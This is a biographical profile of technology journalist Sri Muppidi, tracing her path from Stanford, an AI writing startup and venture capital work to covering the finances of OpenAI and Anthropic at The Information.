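# Sri Muppidi: career and path to covering AI at The Information

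## What did Sri Muppidi study, and what work did she do outside journalism?

Sri Muppidi studied at Stanford, where she helped start a company developing AI writing software, and she later spent about four years as an investor. She wrote for The Economist in 2019 and moved from Business Insider to The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business, in November 2024. She is based in San Francisco and covers artificial intelligence. Her beat has included OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2025, as Roush reported in *Muppidi to cover OpenAI for The Information* (2025).

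Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded The Information in 2013. She is still its editor in chief and chief executive, according to Roush (2026), in *The Information's Lessin explains its growth*. At launch the site carried no advertising and cost $39 a month or $399 a year, which Digiday's *Why a new tech news site spurns ads for subscriptions* called "a tough sell" when so much technology news was free. But five years later, subscriptions brought in over 90 percent of revenue and Lessin had 23 reporters, according to Digiday's *The Information's Jessica Lessin on five years of subscription journalism*. The Information has since dropped its ban on advertising and now offers "brand partnerships" alongside group subscriptions and databases of AI chips and data centers. It describes its subscribers as "busy leaders", which is marketing copy, though the price does favor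 people who use the news at work. Muppidi subscribed before she joined the staff. Her staff page dates her subscription to 2020, the year she went into investing.

A site that charges this much depends on scoops, stories it publishes before any other outlet. The Information labels its own "Exclusive". Many of the scoops in Muppidi's field concern venture capital, money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. A company usually raises it over several funding rounds, selling new shares in each. The early rounds are called pre-seed, seed, Series A and Series B, and they tend to grow as the company does. Each round usually implies a valuation, a price for the whole company. If investors pay $10 million for a tenth of the company, the valuation is $100 million. Private companies seldom publish their accounts, so these figures are often news. They are even bigger news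 for frontier labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which build the most capable AI models.

### Stanford and the internships

Muppidi holds a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in management science and engineering, both from Stanford. In the master's subject, which is part of Stanford's engineering school, students learn to apply mathematics and computing to running organizations. They take courses in optimization, probability, decision-making and starting a company.

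Muppidi wrote a novella about the 2007 recession as her honors thesis in economics, according to a 2024 memo in which Amir Efrati, co-executive editor of The Information, introduced her to the staff. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, printed the memo in full. It doesn't give the novella's title or plot. The memo is the fullest account of her early career, but because it is an employer's welcome note, its account of what she did is more reliable than any praise of her work.

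By the summer of 2019, Muppidi had interned at the World Bank, the Federal Reserve, the Reserve Bank of India and the US State Department, by her own account in the Marjorie Deane Financial Journalism Foundation's *Sri Muppidi joins The Economist as a Marjorie Deane intern*. She worked on human rights at the State Department, according to *Sri Muppidi* on the financial data site Zonebourse, which reproduces an old biography from when she worked in investing. The same page also lists time at Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm.

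An unsigned career profile, *Sri Muppidi*, appears to be a copy of a page she once kept elsewhere, with some employers' names missing. It lists the World Bank work as a short-term consultancy in 2016. It also lists a 2016 Annenberg fellowship at an office that helps form US policy on mass atrocities. This fellowship is probably the State Department internship under another name. The profile lists a gap year for 2017 and 2018, when she traveled, did some consulting, worked in a cafe and drafted a book.

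### Research for H. R. McMaster

In 2018 and 2019, according to the same profile, Muppidi did research for H. R. McMaster, a retired US Army lieutenant general who was President Trump's national security advisor until April 2018. McMaster then joined the Hoover Institution, a policy research center on the Stanford campus, and wrote *Battlegrounds: The Fight to Defend the Free World*, which came out in 2020.

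Her biographies differ on the subject of the research. Zonebourse gives it as "information warfare", while VCDir's *Sri Muppidi*, a page in a directory of investors, gives it as "emerging technologies". The two texts are otherwise so alike that they must be versions of one biography with that phrase changed. The career profile *Sri Muppidi* also lists emerging technologies, and it is the only one of the three that connects the work with *Battlegrounds*. That makes emerging technologies the better-supported description, but both could be true. The book covers both Russian disinformation and competition over new technology, and a researcher could easily have worked on the overlap.

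All of this traces back to Muppidi's own professional bios. None of them cites McMaster or the acknowledgements in *Battlegrounds*, so the size of her contribution is unknown. She kept up the interest while working as an investor, and her writing on defense technology was shortlisted for the 2021 Bracken Bower Prize, which the Financial Times and the consultancy McKinsey awarded for book proposals by young authors.

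### Wordsmith AI

Muppidi co-founded Wordsmith AI in 2018, during her master's. Efrati's memo describes it in 2024 terms, as a startup developing "an AI writing copilot". The older biography on Zonebourse calls it "an NLP startup that aimed to improve the writing process". NLP (natural language processing) is the part of computer science that deals with human language.

Writing software at that time mostly corrected or finished sentences. Grammarly, the best-known product, flagged spelling and grammar errors and suggested tighter wording. Google's Smart Compose, which arrived in Gmail in May 2018, offered to complete a sentence as the user typed. Such a program learns from a lot of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it, then proposes the most likely continuation. This works well for the end of a polite email, where thousands of people have written nearly the same thing,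 but much less well for the third paragraph of an essay. An essay has to stay on its subject and develop an argument over hundreds of words, which the models of 2018 could not do reliably.

The methods were changing that same year. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google published BERT in October. Both language models used transfer learning, in which developers train a model once on a large amount of general text, then adjust it to a particular task with far fewer examples. A small company could therefore start from a model someone else had paid to train. But these were still research releases, and a startup needed people who could adapt and run them. OpenAI did not let outside developers use GPT-3, which could draft passable paragraphs from a short instruction, until mid-2020.

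The market had moved a long way by late 2020. In a guest article for Sierra Ventures' *Why it's an Exciting Time for NLP-based Startups* (2020), QuillBot, which makes a tool for rewording sentences, attributed the field's progress to transfer learning, better hardware and easier access, and described its accessibility to startups as "previously unseen". A few months earlier, Qordoba had become Writer, whose software rewrote a business's text in its house style, and it raised a $5 million seed round that year, according to Contrary Research. So Wordsmith AI was about two years early. Anyone building a writing assistant in 2018 had a sound idea of what people would want, but much weaker models to build it with.

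It is unclear how far the company got. Neither the memo nor the biographies mention a released product, paying customers or outside investment, and they do not name her co-founders. Zonebourse lists her as managing director of a "Wordsmith LLC" in Tennessee until the end of 2020, but this looks like an automatic match on the name, and nothing else connects her with a Tennessee company. A newer company, Wordsmith AI, sells software to in-house lawyers. It dates from 2024 and is based in Edinburgh, according to CodeX TechIndex's *Wordsmith AI*, and it has no apparent link to hers.

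While at Stanford, she also held a fellowship in entrepreneurial leadership named after Threshold Ventures, an early-stage venture capital firm. The fellowship was her first recorded contact with the venture capital business.

### Capchase

Muppidi later worked as a product manager at Capchase, a financial technology company founded in 2020. According to The Org's *Sri Muppidi*, she launched Capchase's first software product, though the page does not include the product's name.

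Capchase finances companies that sell software by subscription. These companies often collect customers' payments monthly but have to pay their engineers and salespeople now. If a customer has signed up for a year at $1,000 a month, Capchase can advance most of the $12,000 at once, and the software company repays it over the following months with a fee. The founders keep all their shares, which is the main attraction over venture capital. The arrangement suits only companies with fairly predictable income, and a startup with no customers has nothing to borrow against.

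The date of her job at Capchase is unclear. The memo mentions the job before her years as an investor, and the career profile *Sri Muppidi*, which gives dates for nearly everything else, leaves it out. Capchase did not exist before 2020, the year she became an investor, so she most likely worked there during a short interval around 2022, when she changed firms.

### Sierra Ventures and Emerson Collective

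Muppidi worked at Sierra Ventures from 2020 to 2022 and at Emerson Collective from 2022 to 2024, according to the career profile. Zonebourse also gives 2020 as the start, and the four-year span matches the memo's total for her time at the two investment firms. Only the profile dates her move between the firms to 2022.

Sierra Ventures is an early-stage investment firm in San Mateo, California, which Peter Wendell founded in 1982. It invests chiefly in software for businesses, as its managing director Tim Guleri explained in NVCA's *Building Better*. Its first investment in a company is typically $1 million to $3.5 million in a seed round, or $4 million to $8 million in a Series A. The firm has an advisory board of technology chiefs from large corporations, who advise on possible investments and coach the startups it backs. Muppidi worked on business software, AI, data analysis, education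 technology and computing infrastructure.

No good source links Muppidi to a particular deal at Sierra, but the firm's announcements show the kind of company it was backing. In November 2020, Sierra led a $1.75 million seed round in Podcastle, whose software turned a written script into speech, using either a stock AI voice or an imitation of the user's own. Her colleague Ben Yu announced the investment in *Our Early-Stage Investment in Podcastle* (Yu, 2020). QuillBot was also in the portfolio, so Muppidi had joined a firm with a stake in the kind of product she had tried to build.

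The firm's articles on AI are just as hard to attribute to individuals. *Opportunities in Machine Learning Operations* (2020), for example, surveys the tools companies need to move machine-learning models from the laboratory into daily use. It covers Muppidi's field and appeared while she worked at Sierra Ventures, but its byline is "Sierra Ventures Team". Such anonymity is normal for junior investors, who find companies, study their markets and check their figures, while the partners make the decisions and usually sign the announcements.

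Laurene Powell Jobs founded and runs Emerson Collective, which combines investing with philanthropy and political advocacy, according to VCBeast's *Emerson Collective*. Its holdings include a stake in The Atlantic magazine. Because it is a company rather than a charity, it can make grants, campaign for laws or buy shares as it sees fit. Muppidi was a senior associate there, a rank below the partners. According to the career profile, she invested in companies from pre-seed to Series B, in AI, education technology and "future of work", investors' term for products that change how people do their jobs.

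The individual deals are missing here too. NeuronFeed's *Emerson Collective*, a list of the firm's investments, includes a $4.6 million seed round in September 2023 for Curipod, which makes AI software for classroom lessons, and a $33 million Series B in May 2024 for Atropos Health, a medical data company. Each sum is the total from all investors. Muppidi may have worked on the Curipod deal, since it closely matches her brief in both stage and subject, but this is only a guess.

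Some investor directories still place her at Emerson. One of them, VC Sheet's *Sri Muppidi*, also describes her as an active reporter and mentions her writing for The Information, but this is not evidence that she does both jobs at once. The page lists OpenAI and Anthropic among Emerson's investments, which may be relevant to her current coverage of AI. But it gives no funding round or date for either investment, and nothing connects Muppidi herself with them.

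## How did she become a reporter?

Muppidi's first recorded job in journalism was at The Economist's London office in 2019. She left for venture capital in 2020 and returned to reporting in 2024 as a fellow at Business Insider. The Information hired her later that year.

### The Economist

The Marjorie Deane Financial Journalism Foundation paid for the 2019 post. Deane wrote about finance at The Economist for about 40 years, and the foundation funds work experience for new financial journalists. The Economist has usually asked applicants for a short article that it could print, and has accepted people without newsroom experience. That suited Muppidi, an economics graduate whose internships had been at central banks and government bodies.

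The Marjorie Deane Financial Journalism Foundation called Muppidi an intern, while the memo printed by Talking Biz News calls her a fellow, but both words refer to the same job. "Intern" is the safer word because the foundation used it at the time and "fellow" sounds a little more senior. In a short note on joining, Muppidi called herself an "avid reader" of The Economist and thanked the foundation, but she didn't explain why she wanted to be a journalist.

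Her work there is hard to trace because The Economist prints nearly all its articles without bylines, a practice meant to give the paper a single voice. Readers can identify an intern's articles only if someone else mentions them.

On November 21, 2019, the Marjorie Deane Financial Journalism Foundation reported in *The Economist publishes leader and lead note by Marjorie Deane intern* that Muppidi had written both pieces for that week's print edition of The Economist. A leader is an editorial that gives the paper's own view, and a lead note is the main article in one of its sections. The foundation did not give the title or subject of either piece.

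Five years later, The Information's editors wrote in the memo that Muppidi had "pitched and penned" a leader on technology companies' struggle to make software or devices suitable for women, which they called "a rare feat for a fellow". This is very likely the leader from November 2019, since an intern is unlikely to have written two. The lead note may have been on the same subject, but this is a guess based on the fact that The Economist often runs a leader alongside a longer report in the same issue.

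The subject was topical. In *Invisible Women*, published that March, Caroline Criado Perez argued that designers who treat men as the standard human make phones too big for many women's hands and speech recognition that works better for men. Apple's Health app was a well-known example, because it could record copper intake when it came out in 2014 but had no way to track periods.

The memo also mentions that Muppidi wrote about Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for training AI. The best match is *Data-labelling startups want to help improve corporate AI*, an article in The Economist's October 19, 2019 edition that quotes Scale AI's boss, Alexandr Wang. The date and subject fit, but the article is unsigned and nothing directly links it to her.

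According to the article, companies were spending heavily on AI, but only one in five of those aware of machine learning had built it into their main business. One reason was a shortage of good data. In supervised learning, then the most common form of AI, a program learns to recognize a cat, for example, from thousands of pictures that people have labeled. Few companies wanted to do the labeling themselves, so an industry had grown up to do it for them.

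Much of the work went to people in low-wage countries. A Pakistani software engineer had recently earned $200 for sorting 4,500 pictures by the sport they showed, or about four cents a picture. People make mistakes, though, and a model trained on wrong labels learns the mistakes too. The startups in the article dealt with this in different ways:

- Scale AI had its own algorithms label the data first, then had people check the results. Wang put its revenue growth at tenfold, from a few million dollars the year before.
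- Labelbox helped companies measure how accurate their labels were.
- AI.Reverie did without human labelers. It used video-game techniques to generate scenes that came with labels, including fog and underwater views that are hard to photograph in large numbers.

The article ends with unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data and could threaten all of them. Labelbox's boss, Manu Sharma, called it "primarily an academic pursuit". The article was right to suggest that this might not last, since the language models behind today's chatbots get most of their training from unlabeled text. But the labeling business survived because AI companies also pay people to write and rate answers. Scale AI benefited, and Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of it in 2025.

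If the article is hers, Muppidi was writing about the supply of training data three years before ChatGPT. Either way, the memo shows that she covered an AI company during her first job in journalism.

### The Bracken Bower Prize

Muppidi kept writing after she became an investor. Her work on defense technology made the shortlist for the 2021 Bracken Bower Prize, which the Financial Times and McKinsey set up to encourage young authors "to tackle emerging business themes". The prize offered £15,000 for the best business book proposal. Authors had to be under 35 (Goldsmiths, 2021).

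The memo refers only to her "writing on defense tech", but the judges would have read a proposal. Muppidi did not reach the final three. Ines Lee and Eileen Tipoe won that year with *Failing the Class*.

The prize led some authors to a publisher. Jonathan Hillman won in 2019 and published *The Digital Silk Road* with Harper Business two years later. Harper Business also published *Fair Pay* by David Buckmaster, who was shortlisted in 2018 but did not win. Muppidi's shortlisting is the clearest outside recognition of her writing from her years as an investor.

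### Business Insider

The Information's editors wrote that she returned to journalism because she wanted to write again and because, after four years of investing, she realized "she would rather chase news than deals". This is her new employer's account, not her own, though it may well reflect what she told the editors when they hired her.

Her record supports the part about writing. She had written a novella for her thesis and drafted a book during her gap year, and she wrote the prize proposal while working full time in venture capital. There is less evidence of when she came to prefer news to deals.

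Muppidi had been a senior associate at Emerson Collective, but she returned at a junior level as a reporting fellow, a fixed-term post usually held early in a career. Unlike most new reporters, who have to learn these things from outside, she already knew how investment firms work and what they try to keep quiet.

Her July 2024 story on Index Ventures made good use of that knowledge. Index is a large venture capital firm with offices in London and San Francisco, and it invested early in Scale AI. The memo credits Muppidi with the scoop that Index had laid off staff. Venture firms are private partnerships that rarely announce job cuts, so reporters usually depend on current or recent employees. The news was awkward for Index, which announced $2.3 billion in new funds the same month. Layoffs at a firm with that much new money suggest a change of plan more than a shortage of cash.

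The editors also credited her with scoops on "numerous funding rounds for AI startups" and named four companies. The table lists the terms those companies later made public.

| Company | What it sells | Announced (2024) | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanta | Software that helps companies prove they meet security standards | July | $150 million | $2.45 billion |
| Chainguard | Open-source software with known security flaws removed | July | $140 million | $1.12 billion |
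| Abnormal Security | Software that spots fraudulent email | August | $250 million | $5.1 billion |
| Kong | Software that manages how programs exchange data | November | $175 million | About $2 billion |

The memo's term "AI startups" fits this group only loosely, as was common in 2024, when nearly every software company was calling itself an AI company. Abnormal Security built its product on machine learning, which it uses to learn how a company's staff normally write to each other and to flag messages that don't fit. The other three sell security or infrastructure software that AI companies also need.

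Reporters usually have time to get scoops like these because a funding round takes weeks to complete. The investors and the company agree on a price, lawyers draw up the documents, and the company then picks a day to announce the round. Meanwhile, many people know the terms, including investors who lost the deal. Some of the terms also appear in public filings. Most American startups are registered in Delaware, where a company generally has to amend its charter before it can issue a new class of shares. The amendment often shows the price per share, which a reporter can use to estimate the valuation.

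The editors were crediting Muppidi with the Kong story in October, before the company announced the funding round in November.

The Information had hired her to cover venture capital and startups, but that autumn she reported more directly on AI. She wrote about OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round, which closed in October and valued the company at $157 billion. She also covered Glean, which makes AI search software for offices, and returned to Scale AI, five years after her time at The Economist. Another article was about Eureka Labs, a startup founded by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's original researchers. Eureka Labs combined AI and education technology, two of the fields in which she had invested.

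## How did her beat move from startups to OpenAI and Anthropic?

The Information hired Muppidi in October 2024 to cover venture capital and startups. Over the next ten months she wrote more and more about what AI companies earned and spent, and in August 2025 she became the site's beat reporter on OpenAI and Anthropic. Other reporters have started covering both companies since June 2026, so she may no longer have that beat.

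### The first months

Roush (2024) published the memo about her appointment on October 23 as *The Information hires three new reporters*. Of the other two hires, Kevin McLaughlin was to cover business technology, AI and cloud computing, and Catherine Perloff the overlap of media, advertising and AI. Muppidi's brief, as Talking Biz News printed it, was only "venture capital and startups". That still gave her plenty of AI to write about, since AI companies were taking a large share of venture funding. AI accounted for 46 percent of US startup deals, or $97 billion, according to an item in her archive at The Information from around the turn of the year.

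She started on November 4, the day before the presidential election, and her first stories were about TikTok. She wrote with Juro Osawa and Erin Woo about how the app had courted conservatives before Donald Trump's win, and with Kaya Yurieff about its battles with misinformation. Her earliest solo exclusive in The Information's archive was the kind of startup story she had joined to write. She reported that Forward, a health company that sold a "doctor in a box", was shutting down. She then reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a former Facebook director to lead its AI policy work.

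By December 2024 she was writing about AI companies' forecasts. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was promising fast growth and healthy profit margins. Runway, which sells AI video software, expected to triple its revenue in 2025. Startups usually show such forecasts to investors when raising money, so they have a reason to be optimistic. A few months later, Muppidi wrote a less flattering story about Perplexity for The Information, *For Google Challenger Perplexity, Growth Comes at a High Cost*.

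Another December story was about funds that sell access to shares in SpaceX and OpenAI. Ordinary investors can't buy shares in a private company on a stock exchange. Someone who can get the shares may set up a fund that owns nothing else, then sell stakes in it. The buyers own part of the fund, not the shares themselves, and they usually pay fees. If a fund takes 5 percent at the start, only $95,000 of a $100,000 investment goes into shares, which then have to rise by more than 5 percent for the investor to break even. The fund may also charge a fee on any profit.

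### More stories about AI finances

In early 2025 she was still covering a wide range of companies. Her archive at The Information from around February includes these stories:

- Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models for businesses, had reached a revenue pace of $70 million a year.
- Thinking Machines Lab, the new company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was discussing a $1 billion funding round.
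- The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, expected most AI investments to lose money.

She also wrote about venture capital itself, including a story on investors' stakes in venture funds that were for sale at a discount.

By the summer, she was spending much more of her time on the two largest AI startups. On July 23, 2025, she reported for The Information that the investment firms Founders Fund and Dragoneer had each committed more than $1 billion to OpenAI's latest funding round. She also covered Anthropic's talks to raise money at a $170 billion valuation, and reported that the cost of the shares OpenAI gave its staff had grown larger than its revenue. She and Valida Pau also covered the finances of AI safety, reporting that startups selling safeguards for AI models still had modest revenue.

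### The August 2025 announcement

On August 25, 2025, Roush reported that Muppidi would "expand on her coverage of the business of the biggest AI startups" and become the beat reporter on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the notice, she would have "a head start" in covering the two companies as they grew because she had regularly reported on their finances and projections, along with those of other fast-growing AI firms, and had covered OpenAI's dealings with important partners such as Microsoft.

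Her articles from that summer support this account. The assignment made official what she was already doing and narrowed her range. Five consecutive entries from October 2025 in her archive at The Information are about OpenAI or Anthropic, and she wrote all five alone. They cover OpenAI's new web browser, its purchase of a small startup, and its demand for AI chips, as well as Anthropic's talks with Google over a cloud computing deal and its preparations to buy startups.

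The last of these led to a scoop on December 2, when Muppidi reported for The Information that Anthropic was in advanced talks to make its first acquisition, a company that makes tools for programmers. Anthropic announced the same day that it was buying Bun, whose software runs programs written in JavaScript.

A former investor on this beat could face a conflict of interest if she owned shares in a company she wrote about. Business newsrooms commonly restrict what reporters may own for this reason. Muppidi's staff page discloses her past work as an investor in AI startups. It doesn't mention her personal holdings, and her past jobs are not evidence that she has any.

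### OpenAI's $115 billion forecast

Eleven days after the announcement, on September 5, 2025, The Information published *OpenAI Says Its Business Will Burn $115 Billion Through 2029* under Muppidi's sole byline. The headline refers to a forecast that OpenAI had given its investors but had not published.

Cash burn is how much more cash a company pays out than it takes in. OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue and a little over $8 billion in cash burn in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*. It therefore planned to pay out roughly $21 billion. A forecast of cash burn is also a rough forecast of how much money a company will need to raise, because the difference has to be covered.

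Cash burn differs from an accounting loss. Paying employees in shares reduces OpenAI's reported profit but uses no cash. When a company buys servers, it spends the cash at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

Muppidi opened the story with good news for shareholders, reporting that ChatGPT revenue was growing faster than OpenAI had projected six months earlier. But the company expected the cost of developing its AI and other data center expenses to grow even faster, so its projected cash burn for 2025 through 2029 had risen by about $80 billion.

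The table shows where the increase came from, year by year. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* compared Muppidi's numbers with the previous forecast, and The Decoder later added a third forecast that The Information reported in early 2026. A minus sign means OpenAI expected to burn cash, and a plus sign means it expected to generate cash. The totals are sums of the rounded yearly figures.

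| Year | Forecast in early 2025 ($ billion) | Forecast in Muppidi's story ($ billion) | Forecast in early 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| Total | −34 | −116 | −226 |

About two-thirds of the $80 billion increase fell in 2028 and 2029, while the estimate for 2025 hardly changed. OpenAI had expected to be generating cash by 2029 but now expected to still be burning it. Forecasts that far ahead are less reliable, and OpenAI nearly doubled the total after only about six months. Muppidi's story was a good guide to what OpenAI was telling investors in the summer of 2025, but not to how much cash it would burn by 2029.

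Other outlets picked up the story within a day. Reuters' *OpenAI expects business to burn $115 billion through 2029, The Information reports* (2025) repeated the main figures and noted that the original cited no source. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025), which Fortune carried, added that OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030 and was developing its own server chips and data centers to control the cost of renting them. EMARKETER, a market research company, concentrated on revenue, reporting that OpenAI had cut its five-year forecast for sales of its models to software developers by $5 billion and its forecast for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, by $26 billion.

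All of these accounts relied on The Information, so they add no independent evidence to Muppidi's story. Some of them also blurred the meaning of the number. Wong called the $115 billion "spending", which can't be right if computing alone was to cost more than $150 billion over a period only one year longer. Muppidi used the word loosely too, writing in a column for The Information the following week that OpenAI expected "to spend nearly $115 billion" by 2029.

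That column, *The $115 Billion Reason OpenAI Will Raise More Money*, was about where the cash might come from. OpenAI had raised money easily so far, and a recent sale of employees' shares had valued it at $500 billion. But Muppidi thought it might need to look beyond venture capital, for example to project financing, in which lenders fund a particular project, such as a data center, and expect to be repaid from the income it earns. The company can build without selling more shares, but it has to make the payments even if demand falls short.

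### Anthropic's forecasts

Muppidi also reported on Anthropic's finances. In early November 2025, she wrote for The Information that the company projected $70 billion in revenue and $17 billion in cash flow for 2028. Anthropic expected to start generating cash as soon as 2027, three years earlier than OpenAI expected to.

By early 2026, Anthropic had raised its revenue forecast for that year by 20 percent, to $18 billion, but had pushed back the date it expected positive cash flow to 2028, Muppidi reported for The Information. Its expected costs must therefore have risen by more than its expected revenue. Server spending is the most likely reason, because training and running models is a frontier lab's biggest expense.

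The revenue forecasts soon looked far too low. Anthropic told investors on October 14, 2026, that it had taken in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). That was nearly as much as it had forecast for the whole year. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion in a year, close to what it had once projected for 2028. It was also profitable on an adjusted basis, which excludes some costs.

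Muppidi had reported Anthropic's own expectations, which turned out to be wrong. She returned to the subject in March 2026 with a column for The Information, *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth*.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Muppidi's work on OpenAI's finances also led her to cover who controls the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit controlled this arm, which capped investors' returns. OpenAI later wanted to give investors ordinary shares, but critics feared this would weaken the nonprofit and its mission.

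She discussed the dispute as a guest on the Tech Policy Podcast, produced by TechFreedom, a think tank in Washington. The episode, *OpenAI's Tumultuous Corporate Reboot*, covers the attempt to change OpenAI's structure and "the resulting power struggle over the company's future". Its notes link to her $115 billion story and to articles on the campaigns against the plan and the nonprofit's proposed stake of more than $100 billion. Her story bears fairly directly on the dispute because a company that expects to burn so much cash needs large investors, who usually want shares with no limit on their return.

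OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control and received about 26 percent of the new for-profit company. Muppidi and her colleague Aaron Holmes then wrote an explainer, *What the OpenAI Restructuring Means*.

She also appeared on TITV, The Information's video program, on November 10, 2025. Her latest articles had covered OpenAI's request for a tax credit to help pay for data centers and chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that the company would reach $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. Neither the podcast's notes nor her staff page includes her personal views on AI risk or governance.

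### Her work in 2026

In early 2026, Muppidi reported for The Information that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were in talks to invest up to $60 billion in OpenAI. In February, she and two colleagues reported that Amazon's contribution of up to $50 billion could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities.

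On March 4 alone, her name was on five exclusives in The Information:

- OpenAI had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue.
- It had chosen two law firms to prepare for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.
- It was scaling back its plans for shopping inside ChatGPT.
- It had held early talks with The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, about selling ads.
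- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told employees that the Trump administration disliked the company partly because it had not praised Trump enough.

She wrote only the first of these alone. Perloff, who had joined The Information with her in 2024, worked on the advertising story.

Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so $25 billion means about $2.1 billion a month. A company's actual revenue for the full year may be higher or lower. Muppidi attributed the $25 billion figure to a person familiar with it. She also reported, with support from a second person, that annualized revenue had been $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above Altman's forecast. Readers have a little more to judge in these stories than in the $115 billion story, but they still have to trust her choice of unnamed sources.

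A scoop about a plan can also go out of date quickly. On March 10, Muppidi and Stephanie Palazzolo reported that OpenAI would soon put its Sora video generator into ChatGPT. Two weeks later, The Information reported that OpenAI had decided to shut down the Sora app.

Her coverage also came to include politics after the Pentagon announced that it would cut ties with Anthropic over the company's safety requirements. Muppidi was one of four reporters on a March 3 story about how this threatened Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a software company that had supplied Anthropic's models to the US government.

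On May 12, 2026, she and Holmes reported for The Information that Microsoft had generated more than $30 billion in revenue from OpenAI's technology and spending. For three years, Microsoft had been the only cloud provider allowed to sell OpenAI's models, but businesses bought more access to them directly from OpenAI. The August 2025 notice had singled out her coverage of the relationship between the two companies as one of her strengths.

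Three weeks later, her colleagues' assignments began to change. On June 3, Erin Woo, who had worked with her on the first TikTok story, took OpenAI as her "primary beat" (Roush, 2026, *The Information's Woo moves to the OpenAI beat*). Cory Weinberg started covering Anthropic the same month, and The New York Times later hired him to do the same. Talking Biz News reported that Jemima McEvoy has since taken on OpenAI as well. Weinberg and Pau were among the reporters who covered Anthropic's plans for an IPO that autumn.

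None of these staff notices mentions Muppidi. She may share coverage of the two companies with the newer reporters, or she may have moved to another part of AI. In late August 2026, almost three months after Woo's move, her staff page said only that she covered AI.
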